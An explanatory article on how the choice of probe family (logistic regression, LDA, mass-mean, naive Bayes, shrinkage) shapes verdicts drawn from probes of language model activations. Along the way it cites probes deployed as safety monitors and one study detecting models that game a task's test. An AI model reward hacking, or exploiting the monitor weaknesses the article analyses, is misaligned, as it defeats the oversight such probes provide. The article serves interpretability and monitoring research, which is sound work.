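# How the choice of probe family biases conclusions about what a model knows

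## What a probe is and how its form can affect a verdict

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry a given piece of information. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of several thousand numbers. Engineers don't assign meanings to these numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing by looking at them. But if a simple classifier can predict from the activation whether a sentence is true, the activation must contain something that correlates with truth.

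Whoever trains the classifier decides in advance what kinds of function it can compute and the criterion for choosing among them. Different decisions can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

### Origins and current uses

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the standard survey of the method, traces probing to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (one fixed vector per word). The name came a year later in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks without altering the networks. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error in naming the object in a picture fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. Other researchers applied the idea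 to translation systems and sentence embeddings. By 2021 there was enough criticism of probing for Belinkov to organise his survey around it. He discusses weak baselines, which make it hard to tell whether a score such as 87.8 is high or low, as well as disagreement over which classifier to use and researchers treating correlation as explanation.

Companies now run probes on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive largely because they need little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers estimate that a linear probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations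 per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model that does the same job. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for detecting when a model games the test of a task instead of doing the task.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

In a simple example from *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries and labeled each statement true or false. They ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, and recorded the layer 15 activation over the closing punctuation mark, where an earlier experiment had suggested that the model stores information about the whole sentence. Each statement gave one activation *x* and one label.

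A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant to get a single score, *s* = *w*·*x* + *b*. Training adjusts the weights and the constant so that the scores match the labels as well as possible, usually by lowering the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe assigns more probability to the wrong label. The language model stays frozen during training.

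Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on a random 80% of the statements and, when testing on the same kind of statement, used the remaining 20%. An activation of Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, has 3,584 coordinates. Unless the points are arranged in an unusual way, a linear probe trained on 1,000 statements in a space that large can reproduce any labelling of them, even one made by tossing coins. A perfect score on the training data is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a real pattern, so researchers need to test it on held-out data. If they also tune a layer or a threshold, they need a third portion of data. Kramár and colleagues keep training, validation and test prompts apart, and their test sets also differ in kind from the training data.

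Two measures recur in this literature, accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly, and it depends on the threshold above which a score counts as "true". AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, and it needs no threshold. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones scores of 0.9, −0.5 and −1.2. With the threshold at zero, it gets five of six right, an accuracy of 83%. Eight of the nine possible pairs of a true and a false statement are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89. Adding 3 to every score leaves the AUROC at 0.89 because the order doesn't change, but accuracy drops to 50% because every score now exceeds zero. If the signs of the original scores are reversed instead, the AUROC becomes 0.11. A probe without any signal would score about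 0.5, so a value this far below that means the probe does separate true statements from false ones, but in the wrong direction.

Neither measure is enough to judge how well a probe will work as an alarm, because an alarm must work at a very low false positive rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, also report recall, the share of positive examples that a probe catches, at a threshold where it wrongly flags only 1% of the negatives. On an honesty test, with 50 to 150 positive training examples, changing the mix of training data raised AUROC by 0.007 and recall by 0.041.

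### What people conclude from a probe

The conclusion that somebody draws from a probe will be called its verdict here, and verdicts come in three kinds that need different evidence.

The oldest verdict drawn from probes is that information is present or absent. Alain and Bengio describe inserting probes as a way to ask whether a part of the model contains any information about some factor. Belinkov quotes several early papers that concluded from a low score that the representation lacked the property. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence that information is present, but lists inferring absence from low accuracy among the method's inappropriate uses, since the probe may not have been expressive enough.

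Other verdicts concern where the information is, such as in which layer or neurons, and how it is encoded, such as along a single direction or in a more complex way. Marks and Tegmark conclude that sufficiently large models represent the truth of factual statements linearly. This claim about encoding is much stronger than the claim that the information is present.

A monitor is used to decide whether someone should block or review each individual request or output. That decision depends partly on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs on validation data by minimising a weighted combination of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in harmless traffic.

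### The probe family

A probe family is a set of functions and the training objective used to select one of them as the probe. The set determines whether the probe can be nonlinear, which layers and tokens it takes as input, and how it merges them. Tyagi and Heimersheim, for example, combine a few basic types of probe with four ways of merging the tokens of a text to get thirteen probes. Even when two probes are both linear, different objectives generally produce different probes. Logistic regression fits the log-odds of the label, while the mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations on true and false inputs as its direction.

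*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalizes this idea. It calls the set of models an observer may use a "predictive family". It measures the information an activation carries about a label by how much better the family's best model predicts the label with the activation than without it. If the family contains every possible model, this quantity is Shannon's mutual information, the usual measure in information theory. For any smaller family, the amount depends on the family as well as on the activations.

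In ResNet-50, each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer, so in Shannon's sense no layer can contain more information about the picture's label than its predecessor. Yet Alain and Bengio's linear probes did better and better with depth, because the label became easier for a linear classifier to extract. Unlimited probes with unlimited data could never have done better at a later layer than at an earlier one, so their results would have given no reason to say that the network builds up its answer gradually.

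### How the family can bias a verdict

**The true pattern lies outside the family.** Suppose that one coordinate of the activation equals 0 for every true city statement, and that an equal number of false statements split evenly between −1 and +1. The coordinate completely determines the label, since any threshold between 0 and 1 on its square separates the classes. But if logistic regression is trained on the unsquared coordinate, its best weight is zero by symmetry, so it gives every statement a probability of one half and its AUROC is 0.5. The definition of the family should also include the training objective, because a linear classifier that cuts at −0.5 labels three quarters of the statements correctly, but the logistic regression objective does not select it.

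In real data nobody knows the pattern beforehand, so a probe's failure is hard to interpret. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports a preregistered test of whether a model's activations carry information about a state that the model did not choose. The probe performed near chance on 293 pairs of examples, although the model had passed the behavioural test set as a precondition. Two explanations fitted this result equally well: the activations did not make the information accessible under those conditions, or they did and the probe could not extract it.

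**The family needs more data than there is.** A flexible family may contain the right function and still not yield it, because a larger probe takes more examples to train, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how much this matters. They built six datasets of up to a million labels each, one of them made of true and false factual statements, and trained probes on 20 models with anything from 32 labels to the full million. With few labels every model of the Qwen2.5 series sat near chance on the factual statements. As labels accumulated, the error (1 minus the AUROC) fell towards a floor that was lower for larger models. For a probe that takes in all layers and all tokens, they fitted the curve

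error = *F* + (0.5 − *F*) × 3,400 / (3,400 + *D*√*N*),

where *F* is the floor, *D* the number of labels and *N* the model's size in billions of parameters. Put 1,000 labels into the formula and the 0.5-billion-parameter model comes out with an AUROC of about 0.56, the 72-billion model with about 0.82. A researcher with those data might well report that the small model hardly represents truth at all. With a million labels its measured AUROC was also 0.82. (The formula misses the measurements by 0.03 on average, so the first two figures are rough.)

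The number of labels can also affect which probe looks better. Wu and Wei compared the all-layer probe with a logistic regression on the last token at one layer. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the logistic regression did better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the all-layer probe did better with more. Two laboratories studying the same model could therefore disagree about whether the last token suffices only because their datasets differ in size.

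Probes do not always need thousands of labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained useful probes for spam and dishonesty with ten positive examples or fewer, and found that adding many negative examples raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. Differences between the tasks can reconcile the two results. Tyagi and Heimersheim call spam a relatively simple concept for current models, and Wu and Wei observe that in many public safety datasets the words alone reveal the label, so probes score close to the maximum with few labels. Wu and Wei prevented this by pairing examples that share every word except those that decide the label. The amount of data a probe family needs therefore depends on the task, and the number of examples that sufficed for spam is not a reliable estimate for subtler concepts.

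**Several probes in a family can fit the data equally well, and the training objective determines which one results.** Suppose two neurons always agree in the training data, with the first at +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second at +1.1 and −1.1. A probe can classify perfectly using either neuron or any blend of the two. If the objective penalizes the sum of the squared weights, training spreads the weight almost evenly over both neurons. If it penalizes the sum of their absolute values, all the weight goes to the second neuron, because a smaller weight there has the same effect. A researcher using the first penalty would report that two neurons share the representation of truth, while one using the second would report that it lies in a single neuron. No test on the same kind of data can distinguish the two probes. But if the second neuron is zero for some new type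 of statement, the probe with spread weights still works, while the other gives every statement of that type the same score.

Something similar happens in real models. Marks and Tegmark trained a logistic regression and a mass-mean probe on the city statements, then added each probe's direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while the model judged false statements about the meaning of Spanish words. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model confidently treats false statements as true, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the mass-mean direction 0.77, even though the two probes classified those same Spanish statements with very similar accuracy. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models handle conflicting instructions, likewise finds that three standard linear methods separate the classes cleanly but yield three geometrically distinct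 directions. Any of these directions can be used to classify more examples of the same kind, but accuracy alone can't show that one of them is *the* direction of truth or obedience.

### Decodable information and used information

Even a probe from a well-chosen family shows only that information is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses the information to produce its output. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on probing gives the example of a probe that might recover the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy, though the model probably doesn't use the count. A higher score also doesn't imply a larger role. In a speech model that *Beyond Decodability* (2026) examines, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't mean that the speaker's identity does more to shape the activations.

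A probe can recover the correct answer from a model even when the model answers incorrectly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer did so in 74% of the trials where the model had just answered incorrectly, 37 times the rate of chance.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models endorsed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at that time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' scores for these statements also moved towards "true". But removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%, which suggests that the shift along those directions caused little of the change. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism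 than about the effect, and tested only linear probes.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied one truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the model's activations down into learned features and ranked them both by how strongly the probe weights them and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features reversed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only by probe weight reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. On a held-out half of the data, the gap was smaller, at 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features, so the probe-only features may also affect the model's answers slightly.

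Models sometimes use the information that a probe can decode. Marks and Tegmark changed the model's judgements by moving its activations along the mass-mean direction, which would hardly have worked if the model didn't use that information. Belinkov cites studies with evidence for and against such use. How much it matters whether the model uses the information depends on the verdict. To explain why a model gave an answer, a researcher has to show that the information contributed to it. A monitor has an easier task because it only has to detect, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes. It can correctly flag a harmful request using information that the model never uses, as long as that information is reliably present when the request is harmful.

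## Generative and discriminative probes

Logistic regression and the mass-mean probe both produce a single direction, but adding those two directions to a model's activations can have very different effects. The mass-mean probe is generative, while logistic regression is discriminative. A generative probe models the distribution of activations within each class, such as true and false statements, and then applies Bayes' rule to find the more probable class for a new activation. A discriminative probe models only the probability of the label given the activation. A generative probe uses examples more efficiently if its model of the activations is correct, but more examples won't fix errors caused by a wrong model.

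### From two Gaussians to one direction

Suppose that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Class 1 has mean *m*₁ and class 0 has mean *m*₀. Both share a covariance matrix *S*, which holds the variance of each coordinate within a class and the extent to which coordinates rise and fall together. The log-density of class *k* at an activation *x* is

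log *p*(*x* | *k*) = −½ (*x* − *m*ₖ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*ₖ) + *c*,

where *c* depends only on *S* and the number of dimensions. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class 1 are the difference between the two log-densities plus log(π₁/π₀), where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the two classes. The constant *c* cancels at once. Multiplying out the quadratic expression gives three terms per class: −½*x*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*x*, *m*ₖᵀ*S*⁻¹*x* and −½*m*ₖᵀ*S*⁻¹*m*ₖ. The first contains no class mean, so it is the same for both classes and cancels too. What remains is

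log-odds = (*m*₁ − *m*₀)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *x* − ½(*m*₁ᵀ*S*⁻¹*m*₁ − *m*₀ᵀ*S*⁻¹*m*₀) + log(π₁/π₀).

This has the form *w*·*x* + *b* with the direction *w* = *S*⁻¹(*m*₁ − *m*₀). Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) estimates the two class means and the shared covariance *S* from the training data and plugs them in. The result is linear only because the classes share a covariance. If each class has its own covariance, the quadratic terms remain and the probe becomes quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA).

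The same assumptions give the AUROC of any linear probe. Write Δ for *m*₁ − *m*₀. Within each class the score *w*·*x* has variance *w*ᵀ*Sw*, and the class averages of the score differ by *w*·Δ. The score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one is therefore Gaussian with mean *w*·Δ and variance 2*w*ᵀ*Sw*, and the chance that it exceeds zero is

AUROC = Φ(*w*·Δ / √(2 *w*ᵀ*Sw*)),

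where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The LDA direction makes this as large as possible, and the value it reaches is Φ(*D*/√2). Here *D* = √(Δᵀ*S*⁻¹Δ) is the Mahalanobis separation, the distance between the class means measured in units of the spread within the classes. A separation of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, 2 gives 0.92 and 3 gives 0.98. As Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out, no other score can do better on such data, so a nonlinear probe would gain nothing.

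### Mass-mean, naive Bayes and logistic regression

If *S* is a multiple of the identity matrix, activations spread equally in all directions. *S*⁻¹ then only rescales the direction, and *w* points along *m*₁ − *m*₀. This is the mass-mean probe. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes it as a linear probe with minimal data assumptions. That is a fair description of the computation, which only requires subtracting two averages. But as a classifier, the probe finds the best direction only when the spread and correlations within the classes don't favour a different one, and equal spread in all directions is the simplest way to guarantee that.

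The definition in that paper also leaves out the constant *b* and labels a sentence grammatical whenever (*m*₁ − *m*₀)·*x* is positive. If activations had a single coordinate that averaged 5 for grammatical sentences and 4 for ungrammatical ones, with little spread, this rule would label every sentence grammatical. A researcher who looks only at the AUROC would miss this, because AUROC does not depend on *b*. Subtracting the overall average from the activations first avoids the problem.

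Naive Bayes treats the coordinates as independent within each class. In the Gaussian version with shared variances, this makes *S* diagonal, and each coordinate's weight is the difference between its two class means divided by its variance. Suppose the class means differ by 1 on each of two uncorrelated coordinates, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 100. The mass-mean probe weights them equally and gets an AUROC of 0.56, because nearly all the variance in its score comes from the noisier coordinate. Naive Bayes gives that coordinate a hundredth of the other's weight and gets 0.76.

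Logistic regression uses the same linear form without estimating the means or *S*. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, it chooses *w* and *b* to minimise the sum of log(1 + exp(−*y*(*w*·*x* + *b*))) over the training examples. If the two classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, logistic regression converges to the LDA direction with unlimited data. It also gives the correct log-odds for many other distributions, because it only requires the log-odds to be linear in *x*.

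For an activation of 3,584 coordinates, as in Qwen2.5-7B, the probes differ enormously in how much they have to estimate:

| Probe | Direction | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | *S*⁻¹(*m*₁ − *m*₀) | 6,431,488 (two means and a full covariance) |
| Naive Bayes | (*m*₁ − *m*₀) divided by the variance, coordinate by coordinate | 10,752 (two means and the variances) |
| Mass-mean | *m*₁ − *m*₀ | 7,168 (two means) |
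| Logistic regression | no formula; the minimum of the cross-entropy | 3,585 (the weights and the constant) |

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each with variance 1 within a class and with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The class means differ by Δ = (1, 0). For example, longer sentences might raise both coordinates, while truth raises only the first.

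The mass-mean probe uses the direction (1, 0), and so does naive Bayes, because the two variances are equal. Here *w*·Δ = 1 and *w*ᵀ*Sw* = 1, so the AUROC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. The LDA direction *S*⁻¹Δ is proportional to (1, −0.8). It has the same *w*·Δ but a much smaller variance, 1 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36, so its AUROC is Φ(1/√0.72) = 0.88. The second coordinate carries no information about truth by itself, but it reflects sentence length, so subtracting 0.8 times its value removes much of the effect of length from the first coordinate.

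Suppose a new dataset has the same means and variances but a correlation of −0.8. The mass-mean probe doesn't use the second coordinate, so its AUROC is still 0.76. For the old LDA direction, subtracting the second coordinate now adds noise instead of removing it, so the variance of the score rises to 1 + 1.28 + 0.64 = 2.92 and the AUROC falls to 0.66. The old LDA direction outperforms mass-mean only when the correlation is above 0.4.

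A researcher who tested only on the first dataset would conclude that LDA better measures how well the model represents truth, but one who trained on the first dataset and tested on the second would conclude the opposite. Logistic regression wouldn't help, since with enough data it also learns the direction (1, −0.8). The weakness comes from exploiting the correlation between the coordinates, which both generative and discriminative probes can do.

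The example also shows why probe weights are a poor guide to where a model stores information. The second coordinate has the same average for true and false statements, but its LDA weight is almost as large as the first coordinate's, with the opposite sign. Someone who read the weights as a map would wrongly conclude that both coordinates represent truth. Sadeghi and Becker apply a correction from brain imaging. They multiply the weights by the covariance of all the activations, both classes together, which gives the direction along which the classes differ. For the LDA direction, this product is always a multiple of *m*₁ − *m*₀, here (1, 0).

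### How many examples a correct Gaussian model saves

In 1975 the statistician Bradley Efron calculated how much logistic regression loses relative to LDA by not modelling the inputs when each class is Gaussian with a shared covariance. He measured each method's excess error, which is its error rate minus the lowest rate any classifier could achieve. Excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* for both methods as the number of examples *n* grows, so the ratio of the two excess errors gives their relative efficiency. Efron found that logistic regression is typically between one half and two thirds as efficient as LDA, which means it needs one and a half to two times as many examples to do equally well.

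How much efficiency logistic regression loses relative to LDA depends on how far apart the classes are. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, reproduce Efron's figures for classes of equal size. The relative efficiency is 0.995 at a Mahalanobis separation of 1, 0.90 at 2, 0.64 at 3 and 0.34 at 4. Efron's range therefore applies to separations a little above 3, where the best possible probe has an AUROC of about 0.98 or 0.99. In the worked example, where *D* is 1.67, LDA would need only about 5% fewer examples than logistic regression.

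The loss grows with separation because logistic regression learns mainly from examples near the boundary, and few examples lie there when the classes are far apart. Once the probe assigns a true statement a probability of 0.999, that statement barely affects the weights. Most of a well-separated training set has similarly little effect. LDA uses every example to estimate the means and the covariance, however far it lies from the boundary.

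Lee and Wang extended the comparison to support vector machines (SVMs), which look for a wide margin between the classes and don't model probabilities. At a separation of *D* = 3, the SVM's efficiency is 0.54. At the same separation, unequal classes reduce the efficiency of logistic regression, from 0.64 to 0.51 if one class makes up 90% of the data and there are many dimensions. Probes for rare behaviour often have such data. Current work on language models also compares the two losses. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), for example, trains one probe with the logistic loss and another with the SVM's hinge loss, and compares both with the difference in means.

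All of these figures apply when *n* grows while the number of dimensions stays fixed. Lee and Wang checked them in simulations with five dimensions and 50 to 1,000 examples, and found the same ranking. A probe with 3,584 dimensions and 300 examples is very different from these simulations because it has far more dimensions than examples.

### Naive Bayes against logistic regression

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its analysis, the generative probe does better with few examples and the discriminative probe does better with many.

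Ng and Jordan prove that the asymptotic error of logistic regression is no higher than that of naive Bayes, its generative partner. They analyse a version of logistic regression that directly minimises the number of training errors. As the data grow, its error approaches that of the best linear classifier. Naive Bayes also converges to a linear classifier, which by definition can't be better than the best one. To get close to its asymptotic error, logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions *d*.

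Naive Bayes can get close to the accuracy it would reach with unlimited data using a number of examples proportional only to the logarithm of *d*. It estimates each coordinate's means and variance separately, and the chance that any one estimate is off by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially with the number of examples. Having *d* coordinates multiplies the chances of a bad estimate by *d*, but a number of examples proportional to log *d* is enough to keep all the estimates accurate. Going from 768 coordinates to 4,096 multiplies a linear requirement by 5.3 and a logarithmic one by 1.25.

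Good estimates of every coordinate do not guarantee good predictions, because thousands of small errors add up in the score. Ng and Jordan therefore assume that neither class is very rare and that no coordinate has a variance close to zero. They also assume that a fixed fraction of the coordinates differ between the classes by at least some fixed amount, so that the typical score grows in proportion to *d* and the accumulated errors rarely change its sign. Finally, the coordinates must not be so strongly correlated within a class that the score is often near zero anyway.

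They tested the prediction on 15 small datasets from a public repository, eight with continuous inputs and seven with discrete ones, and averaged each result over 1,000 random splits. Naive Bayes generally did better with few training examples, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as the number grew. The exceptions were mostly datasets too small to show logistic regression catching up.

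Xue and Titterington (2008) object in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"* that this comparison changes two things at once. Naive Bayes is generative, but it also assumes a diagonal covariance, which logistic regression does not. The natural generative counterpart of logistic regression is LDA with a full covariance. They repeated the experiments with both diagonal and full LDA, comparing each with logistic regression. They found the crossover in all eight continuous datasets with diagonal LDA and in six with full LDA. With few examples, full LDA did worse than diagonal LDA but better than logistic regression. With many, it overtook diagonal LDA and did about as well as logistic regression. Only three of the seven discrete datasets showed the crossover. In simulations with two-dimensional Gaussian data, the LDA variant that matched the data's covariance did at least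 as well as logistic regression at every sample size.

The worked example helps reconcile these results. With unlimited data and equal classes, naive Bayes would misclassify 31% of the examples there, while LDA and logistic regression would each misclassify 20%. LDA is also generative, so the gap comes from naive Bayes's diagonal covariance. Efron compared logistic regression with a generative model that was correct and had enough data to estimate its full covariance, so the generative model did better at every large sample size. Ng and Jordan used a simpler generative model that was usually wrong, and it did better only while having fewer parameters to estimate helped more than the wrong assumption hurt. They also noted that with fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated full covariance matrix has no inverse, so full LDA can't learn much faster than logistic regression.

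The theorem about the limits covers only linear partners, so it does not apply to the naive Bayes classifier in *Discriminative classification with generative features* (Terner, Petersen and Wang, 2025), which estimates a separate density for each class and coordinate and can therefore have a curved boundary. In simulations with 32 coordinates, this classifier appeared to have lower error than logistic regression with large samples when the data were Gaussian or close to it. The paper also tests a compromise that computes each coordinate's log-density ratio as naive Bayes does, then fits the weights by logistic regression. The compromise had the lowest error in the simulations once the samples were large.

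Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, proved that the logarithmic and linear rates also hold with more than two classes and for the logistic loss that people minimise in practice. They then trained both classifiers on the frozen features of seven deep vision models, using two standard datasets of small images. Naive Bayes approached its own limit faster in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, but it was ahead at small sample sizes in only eight. Six of those eight used the three models trained on labelled or captioned images. In the other six combinations, naive Bayes quickly approached a limit so poor that logistic regression was better throughout. A probe that converges quickly can therefore still do worse at every sample size if its assumptions fit the activations badly.

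### Estimating a covariance from few examples

LDA is the only one of the four probes that needs *S*⁻¹ in full, and this inverse doesn't exist when there are few examples. Estimating each class mean uses up one degree of freedom, so a covariance estimate from *n* examples in two classes covers at most *n* − 2 directions. With 300 examples and 3,584 coordinates, there are at least 3,286 directions in which the training activations appear not to vary within a class. A probe along such a direction can separate the training data perfectly, because it gives every training example of a class the same score.

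Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix. One version adds a constant λ to every variance, so that the direction becomes (*S* + λ*I*)⁻¹(*m*₁ − *m*₀), where *I* is the identity matrix. Another, which *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) sets out, replaces the estimate *S* by

(1 − ρ)*S* + ρ(tr *S* / *d*)*I*,

where tr *S* / *d* is the average variance per coordinate and ρ lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0 this is ordinary LDA and at ρ = 1 it is the mass-mean probe. Adding a λ equal to the average variance gives the same direction as ρ = ½. The Ledoit–Wolf method computes ρ from the data by a formula, without trying out different values. As *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) notes, that formula minimises the expected error of the covariance matrix, not the error of the classifier, so the resulting ρ need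 not be the best one for a probe.

Shrinkage makes the matrix invertible and also makes the probe rely less on the correlation. In the two-dimensional example, setting λ to 1 changes the LDA direction from (1, −0.8) to (1, −0.4). The AUROC therefore falls from 0.88 to 0.84 on the original data, where the correlation holds, but rises from 0.66 to 0.70 on the data with the reversed correlation.

The way the inverse covariance is computed can greatly affect a probe's performance on real activations. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents a detector of harmful intent that requires this inverse, and compares four ways of computing it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The raw inverse gave an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 61.3 out of 100. Keeping only the diagonal gave 85.2, adding a fixed λ gave 86.0 and Ledoit–Wolf gave 86.3. With only 100 examples, the scores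 were 52.1, 78.3, 81.7 and 79.6, in the same order. In both cases, the three remedies differed far less from each other than from the raw inverse. The paper credits Ledoit–Wolf with a particular advantage when there are only 100 examples, but a fixed λ scored higher.

Some related methods get around the missing inverse by discarding every direction without within-class variation. Qu (2026) proved in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* that, when every class has the same number of examples, the directions these methods discard contain everything that distinguishes the class means. The remaining calculation then depends on rounding errors. Changing the number of processor threads shifted the accuracy of several variants by up to 12 percentage points, and of one variant by up to 57. Adding a λ removed the problem.

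### Comparisons on language models

Sadeghi and Becker compared probes across the whole range between LDA and mass-mean on three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They recorded activations for true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and for positive and negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. They used part of each dataset to compute the plain mean difference and (*S* + λ*I*)⁻¹(*m*₁ − *m*₀) for 13 values of λ, then tested all these directions on the rest. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe had a λ close to the average within-class variance and reached an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Accounting for within-class correlations therefore improved the probes considerably, and a researcher who used only the mass-mean probe could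 have concluded that some of the models represent the concept weakly. However, directions nearer to the mean difference worked better for steering the models. The test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if the correlations changed.

The choice of probe can reverse a conclusion. *How Language Models Choose Sides* tests whether the activations of Llama-3.1-8B reveal if the model will obey the system's instruction or the user's when the two conflict. A classifier given only a description of the prompt, such as which kinds of instruction conflict and in what style, predicts the outcome with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.80. The mean difference reached only 0.81 at its best layer, which suggests that the activations add almost nothing to that description. But logistic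 regression reached 0.92 and the covariance-adjusted direction 0.97, so the activations do add a lot.

In the same experiment, the mean difference and the covariance-adjusted direction were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that averaged 0.02 across layers, compared with 0.78 in the two-dimensional example. A cosine as low as 0.02 is possible only if the within-class variance is thousands of times larger in some directions than in others. The mass-mean probe's assumption of equal spread is therefore far from true for such activations.

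Modelling the covariance doesn't always help. Qu compared classifiers on frozen text embeddings from three models, with between 2 and 10 examples per class. The tasks included sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories and news into four topics. One of the classifiers was nearest centroid, which assigns a text to the class with the closest mean. With two classes, it is the same as a mass-mean probe with its threshold halfway between the means. On E5-Mistral, a language model converted to produce embeddings of 4,096 coordinates, LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage beat both nearest centroid and a carefully tuned logistic regression in all 16 settings, by averages of 7.1 and 3.1 percentage points respectively. On BGE-large, an encoder with 1,024 coordinates, the same LDA was worse than nearest centroid in all 16 settings.

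The number of dimensions does not explain the reversal. When Qu compressed the E5-Mistral embeddings to 1,024 dimensions, shrinkage LDA still scored 0.754 on the banking task with five examples per class, compared with 0.719 for logistic regression and 0.633 for nearest centroid. The shape of the embedding space probably explains the reversal, but Qu didn't measure that directly, and E5-Mistral was the only model of its kind in the study. The study also used embeddings of whole texts from models trained to produce them, so the results may not hold for the internal activations of a chat model.

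### Thousands of coordinates and a few hundred labels

Logistic regression avoids estimating *S*, but it still needs regularisation when coordinates far outnumber labels. A linear probe can then nearly always separate the training examples perfectly, and once it does, doubling all the weights lowers the cross-entropy further, so there is no minimum. The direction the probe finds therefore depends on the penalty for large weights. Sadeghi and Becker note that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the direction approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes, which depends only on the examples closest to the boundary. A very heavy penalty keeps the weights so small that the probe gives all examples nearly the same probability. Every example within a class then influences the direction equally, and the result approaches the mass-mean direction, *m*₁ − *m*₀, as it does with heavily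 shrunken LDA.

Two laboratories that both report "logistic regression" may therefore have used quite different probes. Default software settings can also distort a comparison. Qu found that an earlier evaluation that used the default penalty had understated the accuracy of logistic regression by 3 to 4 points in every setting, which made the rival methods look better by comparison.

Even the mass-mean probe, which needs no inverse and no penalty, suffers from a shortage of labels. Suppose its assumption is exactly right, with variance 1 in every direction, and the classes are of equal size. The estimated difference between the means then contains random error in all *d* coordinates, and the AUROC on new data is about

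Φ(*D*² / √(2(*D*² + 4*d*/*n*))).

With a separation of 3, the ideal AUROC is 0.98. With 3,584 coordinates and 300 labels, the probe gets about 0.80, and it would need around 10,000 labels to reach 0.98. For a fixed separation, the number of labels required grows in proportion to *d*, not to its logarithm. This doesn't contradict Ng and Jordan, who assume that a fixed fraction of the coordinates carry a difference of fixed size, so the separation grows with the number of dimensions. If a larger model has more coordinates but represents a concept with the same separation as a smaller one, that assumption fails, and a few more examples are no longer guaranteed to be enough.

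With a few hundred labels, an unregularised LDA probe is useless, and a low score from any of the others is weak evidence that information is absent. It is sensible to fit probes with a range of shrinkage or penalty strengths, including the mass-mean probe at one end, and choose among them by cross-validation, which means training on part of the labelled data, scoring on the rest, and repeating this with different parts. But cross-validation can only find the setting that works best on data like the training data. In the two-dimensional example, it would favour the direction (1, −0.8) and give no warning that the correlation might reverse. Anyone who plans to use the probe on other kinds of text also needs some labelled examples of those texts.

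Comparisons of how well two models represent something are just as sensitive to the choice of probe. On the banking task with two examples per class, E5-Mistral trailed BGE-large by 22 percentage points with Qu's tuned logistic regression and by 12 with shrinkage LDA. With 30 examples per class, the gap was 4 points with logistic regression and 2.5 with LDA.

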